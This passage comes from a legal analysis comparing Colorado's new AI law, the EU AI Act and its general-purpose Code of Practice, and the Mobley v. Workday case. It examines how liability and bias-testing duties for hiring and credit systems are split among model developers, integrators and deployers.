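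In situation B, an integrator builds a CV screener without telling the model's developer. The integrator is clearly a developer under the law, because it sells a product for hiring. The model's developer probably isn't, because it did not design or market its model as a component for consequential decisions. Even if it had, it could argue that it had no actual knowledge of this integration.

Once the model's developer starts to learn what its customers are doing, it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies. The exclusion seems to depend on whether the developer knows about a particular integration, so a general awareness that some customers screen CVs, such as xAI disclosed when it sued Colorado, may not end it. An email from the integrator asking how to rank applicants more consistently might end it. CCIA wants the rules to confirm that neither customer inquiries nor published examples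 that happen to touch on hiring amount to actual knowledge by themselves.

Knowledge alone would still not make the model's developer liable. The applicant would have to show that the developer intended the model to be used this way, marketed or contracted for that use, or otherwise linked the model to it. A court might infer intention if the developer kept selling access to a customer it knew was screening applicants, but the law does not define "intended". The law does not define "contracted" either, so whether a contract that allows all lawful uses is enough is no clearer than it was under the 2024 act.

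The August draft would also require the integrator, as a "midstream developer", to make reasonable efforts to obtain the documentation for any covered ADMT built into its product and pass it on to its customers. The Colorado Department of Law gives the example of a company that sells an application built on other firms' large language models. But the statute requires a model's developer to provide documentation only if it marketed, sold or otherwise supplied the model for consequential decisions. Otherwise, there may be no documentation for the integrator to obtain.

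The law was written for Situation C, where the developer markets its model for hiring or contracts with a lender. The developer must supply the documents, can share liability for discrimination and cannot make the lender cover the developer's share. If the developer tested the model on the lender's past applicants and found a disparity, it can argue that the lender is mostly at fault for going ahead, but only if it told the lender about the disparity. The law gives no guidance on a developer that never tested its model.

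In situation D, a lender downloads open weights and fine-tunes the model on its own loan records. The 2024 act expressly covered systems that developers gave away. The new law refers to companies that develop, sell, license "or otherwise" make a system "commercially available", so it may not cover free downloads, although open weights usually come with a licence. If the original developer released the model for general use, the lender's fine-tuning has probably changed that use, and the law would then no longer cover the original developer. The lender could have become a developer under the 2024 act, but the new law's exclusion for internal systems appears to apply to it. The lender remains liable as a deployer for discrimination against borrowers, but probably nobody has to document the model.

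Changing a model's behaviour does not affect the original developer's liability in the same way as changing its use. If the developer had advertised the weights for credit assessment, the lender's fine-tuning would not change that use. The developer could then face liability even if all the bias came from the lender's loan records, and it would have to rely on the court to assign the fault to the lender.

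### The attorney general's rules

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the notices that follow adverse decisions and the rights of the people affected. He may also issue rules on the rest of the law. Ogletree Deakins reported that the attorney general was seeking views on how to divide responsibilities when a deployer relies on a vendor's tool, and on whether the rules should specify what developers disclose about known limitations.

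The Colorado Attorney General's office filed the first draft of the rules on 11 August. In its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the interim draft is dated 6 October. The public hearing followed on 26 October.

The interim draft rules would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. A company could rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026) explained the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation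 with causation. It would apply, for example, to a recruiter who reads a CV carefully and happens to agree with the model.

This dispute is mostly about deployers, but it also affects developers, who can be liable only if their system materially influenced the decision. If courts hearing discrimination cases adopted the presumption, applicants could more easily prove that influence in a case against a developer.

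Crenshaw also objected to a rule that would require deployers to name the sources of the personal data used in a decision and would presume that deployers know where their vendors' data came from. If the rule survives, developers can expect their customers to ask them where their data came from.

At the hearing, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams argued that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups wanted more time to comply. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw pointed out that this promise would not bind future enforcement. The final rules had apparently not appeared by 20 November, when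 Zweifel-Keegan wrote about the approaching deadline.

### Whether the law rewards developers for not looking

In their July comments, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay urged the attorney general to close "corporate-friendly loopholes" in the law. They were describing the law in general, but its text suggests a more specific objection. If responsibility depends on what a developer markets and actually knows, its safest course is to sell access without mentioning hiring, run no bias tests and never ask customers what they are building.

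Industry groups reply that responsibility should stay with whoever chooses the use. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that the roles of developer and deployer "should turn on intent and configuration". CCIA asked that a deployer's independent decision to integrate a developer's technology, without the developer's knowledge or authorisation, not bring the developer under the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* would also protect the developer of a general-purpose system if it had disclosed the system's capabilities and limitations and had not specifically designed or marketed the system for the use in question. This disclosure requirement is stricter than the law, which protects a developer from liability for unintended uses whether or not it has disclosed anything.

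The reply is convincing for situations A and D, where the developer controls neither the employer's cut-off nor the lender's training data. The objection also overstates how much a developer gains from ignorance. Section 1707 does not mention knowledge, so discovering an unmarketed hiring use does not by itself make a developer liable. A court might still treat continued sales as intention, and CCIA's effort to keep customer inquiries from counting as knowledge suggests the industry takes that kind of risk seriously.

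The objection is stronger for testing. Developers must disclose "known" limitations and risks, and a developer that has never tested its model for bias may have none to report. This is true even in situation C, where the developer knows the purpose and could run the tests cheaply, so it can't use the argument from control as an excuse. The statute therefore gives developers no clear incentive to test, although a court could count the failure to test as fault when it divides the damages, and the law leaves other claims, such as product liability, intact.

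For situation B, the legislature could have used a standard that appears elsewhere in the same law. An update to a system counts as material if the developer "knows or reasonably should know" that it is likely to affect the system's outputs in a relevant way. If the exclusion for components had used those words, a developer could not have relied on never having asked customers about their uses. Asking business customers to declare any consequential use requires no monitoring, though developers might still object that the standard would make them monitor their customers. CCIA has already asked that a ban in a chatbot's terms should suffice without active monitoring.

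## When EU law treats a general-purpose system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, like Colorado's new law, ties a developer's duties to the use it intended. In Colorado that intention matters most after a decision has gone wrong, when a court decides who pays. In the EU the developer must judge before release whether its system is high-risk, meaning that its purpose brings strict duties, including checking for bias. A Colorado developer that never mentions hiring is fairly safe from liability, but the same silence may not help in the EU, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, has proposed that a system presented as suitable for everything should count as suitable for hiring too.

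The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act in July to postpone these duties for hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Models, systems and providers

Under the EU AI Act, only an AI system can be high-risk, not the model inside it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text of the act. The act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a language model. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Articles 51 to 55, which a voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail.

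EU law calls a company a provider if it develops a model or system and puts it on the market, or into use, under its own name. A company that offers a chatbot based on its own model is therefore the provider of both the model and the chatbot. An integrator that sells a CV screener is the provider of the screener, whoever made the model.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. The list includes systems intended to recruit or select people, and to evaluate their creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except when used to detect fraud. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Assessing companies for loans is not on the list. According to the European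 Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this applies even when the lender assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan.

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

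A foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk. Suppose a company presents its software only as a tool for summarising sales meetings, but can guess that some recruiters will use it to rate job interviews. Rating interviews is then a misuse, and the company has none of the high-risk duties. If a system is high-risk for some other reason, however, its provider must take foreseeable misuse into account.

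Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they have little influence on decisions, for instance because they only sort documents into folders. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work or economic situation. A model that ranks applicants or scores borrowers profiles them, so it can't qualify for the exemption.

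Having a human make the final decision does not take a system out of the high-risk category either, as Angene (2026) tells employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. Splitting the work between several programs would not help, because the European Commission would assess the combination as a single system, including a group of AI agents that together serve a high-risk purpose. In the EU, a CV-ranking product is high-risk before any customer uses it, whereas Colorado's law covers a ranking only if somebody uses it and it materially influences the decision.

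### What the provider must do about discrimination

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended, then estimate those risks and any that foreseeable misuse might create. It must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The act does not set an acceptable level of bias and has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

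The provider is responsible only for risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Although the employer decides how far down a ranking to read, the provider can measure how the gap between men and women changes with the cut-off and tell the employer. Article 13 requires instructions that cover foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups.

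Article 10 requires the provider to examine the data it uses to train, validate and test the system for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system, and suit the place and setting in which they will use it. For example, a provider would find it hard to show that a CV screener tested only on American CVs meets this requirement for use in Portugal.

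Article 10 fits a lender that trains a scoring model on its own records better than an integrator that writes a prompt for somebody else's language model and has probably never seen its training data. If a system does not involve training a model, the article covers only the test data. An integrator might argue that this limit applies to its product because it trained nothing, but the product still depends on a model that somebody trained. If the argument fails, the integrator needs information about the training data that only the model's developer can supply.

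To check for bias, providers also need to know which applicants belong to which group, but EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, is not adequate. It also gives this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models. The developer of a general-purpose model can therefore test it using data on real people's ethnicity, though the article does not require such testing.

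One of the conditions is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. This could hinder the cooperation that situation C seems to invite, where a developer contracts with a lender. A lender that relied on Article 4a to process its borrowers' ethnicity apparently could not pass the data to the developer, and would have to run the tests itself and share the results. Data on sex and age are not in this specially protected category.

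Deployers also have to report problems back. Under Article 26, an employer must monitor a high-risk system and, if it identifies a "serious incident", immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which should cover unlawful discrimination. Neither of Colorado's laws had such a duty, but the EU's has gaps. An employer that never compares its rejection rates may have no incident to report, and a bank satisfies the monitoring duty by following the financial sector's governance rules. In situation B, where an integrator builds the CV screener, the employer reports to the integrator, and Article 26 does not require anyone to pass the report on to the model's developer.

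### How a customer becomes the provider

If a firm modifies the intended purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk", and the system becomes high-risk as a result, Article 25 makes that firm its provider. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. An employer that turned a general chatbot into its standard tool for shortlisting applicants could therefore take on all the duties of a provider.

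The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new one. The European Parliament and Council rewrote this duty in July and listed what it includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the provider's obligations
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

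The original provider escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25(4) separately covers companies that supply part of a high-risk system, such as the model. The supplier and the system's provider must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the act. This paragraph has no exception for suppliers whose terms prohibit high-risk uses. Such a ban can release a chatbot company from helping a customer that repurposes its chatbot but, as the paragraph is worded, not from helping an integrator that builds on its model. Breaching either duty can now lead to a fine.

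*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), written by the Brussels think tank CERRE shortly before the amendment, describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the act. An integrator might combine models from three developers and switch between them from week to week. It would then need an agreement with each developer.

The Commission has promised separate guidelines on Article 25, and EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as planned. There was no sign by early December 2026 that the Commission had adopted them. Until it does, it is unclear how much a customer must do to "modify" a system's purpose, and pasting in one batch of CVs may not be enough.

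### When "suitable for everything" includes hiring

Article 25 presupposes that a general-purpose system can start out not being high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 would make that harder. Under paragraph 12, the Commission looks at everything the provider has published or agreed about the system, including the contract, usage policy and advertising. If those materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

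A ban in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the banned use. A company that forbids hiring decisions in its terms but publishes a guide to shortlisting candidates would be the provider of a high-risk system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the draft may set a high bar, because many general-purpose providers mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing. If xAI's European sales material described Grok as a tool for screening CVs, as its Colorado complaint did, the ban in its consumer terms would probably not protect it.

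A developer might reply, much as industry groups did in Colorado, that the user decides a system's purpose. On this view, a chatbot has nothing to do with hiring until a recruiter gives it CVs. The best support for this reading in the AI Act is Article 25, which makes a firm the provider because it changed the system's purpose.

The structure of Article 25 also supports the reply. If the draft is right, a general-purpose system that does not exclude high-risk uses is high-risk from the start, so no customer can make it high-risk by changing its purpose. A system that consistently excludes those uses will usually come with a clear instruction not to turn it into a high-risk system, and that instruction releases the original provider from its duty to cooperate. A change of purpose would therefore trigger that duty for hardly any general-purpose systems, and the legislators seem unlikely to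 have rewritten the duty in such detail for so few cases.

But the user's choice alone does not determine a system's purpose, because Article 3(12) refers to the use intended by the provider and counts advertising as evidence of that intent. A company that tells recruiters its chatbot can screen applicants has stated a purpose, even if the recruiters decide when to use it. Without such a rule, a developer could sell a product for hiring and disclaim that use in a clause that few customers read.

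The draft's reasoning is weaker when a developer has called its chatbot a general assistant and said nothing about hiring. The Commission then relies on the use being foreseeable, although the act classifies foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose as misuse, a distinction the draft repeats two paragraphs earlier. Its approach would also make the chatbot high-risk for credit, exams and every other feasible use in Annex III at once, and nobody could realistically test one product for all of them. Most developers would presumably exclude the whole list and remove the matching examples from their marketing. That would tell honest customers which uses are excluded, but it would not stop a recruiter who ignores the terms.

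The guidelines will not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The European Commission was supposed to issue them by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page invited comments on the draft until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a post by a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not done so by early December.

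The Commission's view matters particularly to chatbot companies because the Commission will usually decide whether a chatbot like ChatGPT is high-risk. The July amendment gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities will supervise other systems, such as an independent integrator's CV screener.

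### The four situations compared with Colorado

In situation A, an employer pastes CVs into a general chatbot. If the developer has presented the chatbot as useful for everything, it is already high-risk under the draft. The developer has a provider's duties, and the employer has the lighter duties of a deployer. In Colorado, by contrast, the developer would face no liability unless it had linked the chatbot to hiring in some way.

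If the developer has consistently excluded hiring as a use, an employer that modifies the chatbot's purpose becomes the provider of a system it cannot inspect, and the developer does not have to help. If the employer has merely misused the chatbot, the system is not high-risk, and neither company has high-risk duties. Colorado's chatbot exclusion could produce a similar gap.

In situation B, the integrator is the provider of a high-risk system because it sells the screener for recruitment. It must manage the risks, examine data for bias and get the written agreement from the model's developer, which requires telling the developer what it is building. This is nearly the opposite of Colorado's law, which excludes a component's maker as long as the maker has no actual knowledge of the integration. If the integrator does not disclose what it is building, there is no agreement and both companies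 fail to comply with Article 25(4), though it would be harsh to fine the developer when its customer hid the product.

The developer in situation C has tied itself to the use by marketing for hiring or contracting with a lender. If it supplies a finished credit-scoring system, it is the provider and has all the duties described above. If it supplies only the model and the lender builds the system for its own use, the lender is the provider and the developer must give the lender information and access. A model developer that knows exactly what its customer is doing may therefore have less legal responsibility under the EU's high-risk rules than in Colorado, where it can share liability for discrimination. However, the distinction between a model and a system is unclear, and a model that comes with an interface and a ready-made credit prompt is probably a system. The AI Act also leaves damages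 to other laws, so it has no equivalent of Colorado's rule dividing them by fault.

EU law differs most from Colorado's in situation D, where a lender downloads open weights and fine-tunes them on its loan records. Colorado's exclusion for internal systems probably leaves nobody with a duty to document the model. The AI Act counts a company that develops a system for its own use as a provider, so the lender must examine its loan records, the source of the danger, for bias. The original developer also has some obligations, because Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source components but not general-purpose models. It is unclear how a developer can reach the required written agreement with everyone who downloads its weights, unless a licence with good documentation is enough.

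### The delay until December 2027

The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore do not yet have an official method for showing that they have examined their data for bias well enough.

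Many existing products will be exempt from the rules for longer. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An integrator that launches a CV screener in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2029 without having examined it for bias under Article 10.

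The amendment does not specify whether replacing the language model inside a product is a significant design change. It probably should count as one, since a new model can reverse the direction of the bias. If it does, an integrator that rents access to a model could lose the exemption whenever the developer retires the old version. A lender that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can keep the same model, and the exemption, indefinitely.

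## EU duties on the model itself, and how discrimination became an optional risk

The AI Act also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, regardless of what their customers build. These duties, in Articles 51 to 55, have applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before the rules on high-risk hiring and credit systems are due to start. None of them expressly requires a developer to test its model for discrimination. Developers of the most advanced models must assess "systemic" risks, but the experts who wrote the EU's guidance on that duty removed discrimination from the list of risks that every such developer must assess.

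### What developers must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, sets out the duties of every developer. A developer must document how it trained and tested the model, include the evaluation results, and give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the act. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

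Developers must give integrators at least the items on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, none of which concerns bias. The items include the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, and the type, origin and curation of the training data.

Developers do not have to produce either set of documents for a model released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless it poses systemic risk. A lender that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on loan records, as in situation D, may therefore receive nothing under Article 53.

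Most large developers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties that independent experts wrote for the Commission. The Commission accepts following the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though it is not conclusive proof. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a Model Documentation Form. Developers who sign the chapter need not use the form, but they promise to document at least everything in it.

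| Information about the model | For integrators | For authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Either the intended uses or the prohibited ones | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of data source, such as web crawling | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
| Subject areas, geography and languages of the data | No | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | No | Yes |
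| Measures, if any, against identifiable biases in the training data | No | Yes |
| Results of bias tests | Not in the form | Not in the form |

Suppose an integrator is building a CV screener for employers in Portugal. It would learn from these documents that the training data came partly from web crawling, roughly how the developer cleaned it, and whether the terms prohibit using the model for hiring, but not how much of the data was Portuguese or whether the developer had done anything about bias. Yet once the high-risk rules apply, the integrator may have to show that the data behind its product suits Portuguese applicants and that it has checked for bias.

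Even the authorities get little information about bias. The form's row on bias covers the training data, not the model's behaviour, and the words "if any" let a developer answer that it took no measures. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have gone further. Developers would have had to describe their tests and the results to the authorities, or say that they had run none. They would also have had to tell integrators which of the act's high-risk uses, if any, they intended the model for. The final form lets a developer list a few intended uses, such as translation and data analysis, without mentioning hiring.

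Developers who sign the chapter promise to give integrators, on request, the additional information they need to understand the model and comply with the act, normally within 14 days. An integrator could request the results of any tests on CVs with different names. But the promise is subject to trade secret protection, and it does not clearly oblige a developer to run a test it has never run. Integrators will have a stronger case for such requests after December 2027, when their own duty to look for bias begins.

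An authority inspecting the Portuguese screener could ask the AI Office to obtain the developer's answer on bias, but would have to keep that answer confidential. The authority may therefore know more about the model's training data than the company whose product it is inspecting.

### What the most advanced models add

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to these.

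The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives the developers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole EU
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks

Whether the second duty covers discrimination depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build.

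Bias in hiring easily meets the last two conditions. If a popular model marks down applicants with certain names, every CV screener built on it may do the same, and the act protects freedom from discrimination as a fundamental right. The first condition is harder to meet, because a much weaker model can also rank CVs unfairly.

### How the drafts treated discrimination

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, included discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, objected that the draft dealt with bias last and "quite narrowly", despite extensive research on bias in existing models.

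The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) distinguished "selected systemic risks" from additional risks for developers to consider. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) report in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that a third draft, in March 2025, renamed the additional risks optional and moved discrimination among them. Only four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The optional list also included privacy, child sexual abuse material and democratic processes. Two of the three writers belonged to the group of nearly 1,000 stakeholders that worked on the Code, and Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer.

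According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a developer would have selected an optional risk for full assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The required outside assessors would have checked only the risks the developer had selected, so nobody would have had to check whether it had left out an important one.

The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, no longer calls discrimination an optional risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, including risks to fundamental rights. It then gives examples that developers "will draw upon" when they list the systemic risks their model could pose, including risks to "freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data".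 Another appendix names "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk.

A developer that signs this chapter must therefore at least consider discrimination, but assessing it in depth is still, in effect, optional. The developer must then decide which of the risks it considered are systemic, and the Code repeats the condition that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. If the developer decides that hiring bias fails this condition, it can stop there without running any bias tests. It cannot drop the four compulsory risks this way, because the Code treats them as systemic for every model in this class. The developer must describe to the AI Office how it identified its risks, but the Code does not expressly require it to give reasons for dropping a particular one.

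The full assessment would address much of what developers otherwise don't know about discriminatory uses. A developer that kept discrimination on its list would have to evaluate the model for it, estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, set criteria for an acceptable risk and hold the model back if it failed them. It would also have to consider the software into which others might integrate the model, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. After release it would have to monitor the model, and the Code suggests collecting information about customers who break the rules on use and the incidents that follow. In situation B, where an integrator builds a CV screener without telling the developer, a developer that did all this would be much more likely to find out.

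### Whether a systemic risk must come from advanced capabilities

The experts who chaired the drafting defended the narrow reading in a statement that accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk is that the risk be specific to capabilities at or beyond the frontier. They had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold. If every harm that a widely used model can cause were systemic, duties meant for a few companies would cover a very wide range of problems, most of which smaller models also cause.

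CDT had already argued against this reading in March 2025, when it criticised the third draft. In its view, the scale of a model's use can make a risk systemic even if the model's newest abilities play no part in it. Its best evidence is Recital 110 of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, which mentions discriminatory content among the possible systemic risks. The recital also states that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach", and that a model's fairness affects them. CDT points out that the recital also includes harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which tells developers to address those risks.

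The drafters have the better argument on the wording of Article 3(65). The definition lists reach as one reason a risk might have a significant impact, so reach can satisfy that condition but cannot replace the link to high-impact capabilities. The legislature put that link in the definition, although CDT complained that the third draft added "an additional layer of conditionality" by requiring it even for models above the threshold. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot remove words from it. The phrase "discriminatory content" also fits racist text more naturally than a ranked list of applicants.

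The recital still makes it hard to believe that the legislature meant to exclude discrimination altogether. Article 51 doesn't fit the narrow reading perfectly either. The Commission can designate a model as risky partly because of its number of users, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note in discussing the model DeepSeek R1. It would be odd to do that and then ignore the risks that come from such wide use.

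If "specific" means that only frontier models can create the risk, ordinary hiring bias is excluded, but so is much harmful manipulation, since weaker models can also write persuasive messages aimed at individuals. The drafters kept manipulation on the compulsory list by limiting it to cases that target large populations or powerful decision-makers and that advanced capabilities make significantly worse. They could have described discrimination in the same way. For example, an AI agent that runs recruitment for thousands of employers with little human review needs capabilities that older models lacked, and a bias in that agent could do far more damage than a bias in a tool that sorts CVs for one recruiter.

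CDT also argued that some discrimination does result from advanced capabilities. It cited research which found that larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is good evidence that discrimination can increase with capability, but the Code treats such an increase as only a contributing characteristic of systemic risk. The research also doesn't show that the trend has continued in newer models, and Gao and colleagues' finding that bias changes direction between models is a reason for caution.

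The Code's appendix classes discriminatory bias as a "propensity", or tendency, of a model rather than a capability. This does not justify treating discrimination as an optional risk on the grounds that the definition is based on capabilities, because the same list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, and the Code treats the loss of control that may result from it as a systemic risk for every frontier model.

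### Whether to assess the model or the finished product

Another argument from supporters of the third draft is known mainly from its opponents. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a 2025 letter to the Commission from groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, says these supporters claimed that risks to fundamental rights arise more clearly in finished systems, so the companies that build those systems should deal with them. A developer could add that it cannot practically assess discrimination in the model because it does not know the job, the prompt or the cut-off.

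Article 3(65) gives this argument little support. A risk that spreads "across the value chain" necessarily does some of its harm in other companies' products, and the same is true of a cyberattack by someone using a customer's tool. The practical objection is stronger. A developer cannot tell from testing its model which employer will discriminate. But Article 55 requires it to assess risks across the EU, not to predict the result at each employer. For that assessment, it can give the model invented CVs with different names and a range of plausible prompts, and estimate how much a bias would matter if many screeners shared it.

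The letter answered that the act requires developers to assess systemic risks regardless of the duties it places on others. That is correct, but it assumes that discrimination is a systemic risk. The letter's stronger argument was that developers' existing safety frameworks would not fill the gap, because many of them, including Meta's and Google's, did not cover bias and discrimination.

The third draft, as CDT quotes it, claimed that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws could address the optional risks better. CDT examined each of those laws. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers a few designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no such assessment. Data-protection law applies to AI models case by case.

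That leaves the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. An integrator can respond to a bias that comes from the model by rewriting the prompt, withholding some of an applicant's details or switching to another model. CDT therefore went too far in arguing that an integrator cannot remove such a bias because redesigning the product does not change the model inside it. Still, an integrator can take these steps sensibly only if it knows about the bias, and the Code does not require the developer to tell it about any bias measures by default.

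The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules for hiring and credit, which also weakens the drafters' case for relying on them. Existing discrimination law still applies to employers and lenders, but until December 2027 the AI Act requires neither the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model nor the integrator to check a CV screener for bias.

### Signatories and enforcement

In April 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list. Both have published models that anyone can download, so the commitments in the Code may not help a lender in situation D even where the open-source exemption doesn't apply. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and show another way that it complies.

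xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It has promised to consider discrimination as a possible systemic risk, but not to fill in the documentation form or answer integrators within 14 days. This is the company that told a Colorado court that human resources staff can use its model to screen CVs.

The AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The easiest case involving bias would probably be about documents, for example if a developer refused to share test results that an integrator needed. A fine for failing to assess discrimination would be much harder to defend, because the AI Office would have to reject the developer's view that hiring bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and the developer could quote the Code's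 chairs in reply. The chairs also asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce these duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The July 2026 amendment removed one legal obstacle for developers who want to test for bias anyway. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a now extends that permission to developers of general-purpose models, among others. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows the article among the act's general provisions and no longer in the chapter on high-risk systems.

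Developers never needed this permission to test a model on invented applicants who differ only in name, because invented people have no personal data to protect. They might need it to test on real applicants, which can reveal problems that tests on invented ones miss. But few model developers have records of real applicants and their ethnicity. Employers and lenders are more likely to have them, but Article 4a does not let them pass the sensitive data on.

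## Mobley v. Workday and the liability of a supplier for its customers' hiring decisions

Neither Colorado's new law nor the EU's rules for hiring systems apply yet, so the main test of a supplier's responsibility is an American lawsuit under older employment laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected job applicants are suing Workday, which supplies screening software, rather than the employers. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed part of its hiring over to the supplier's software. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

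### What the applicants allege

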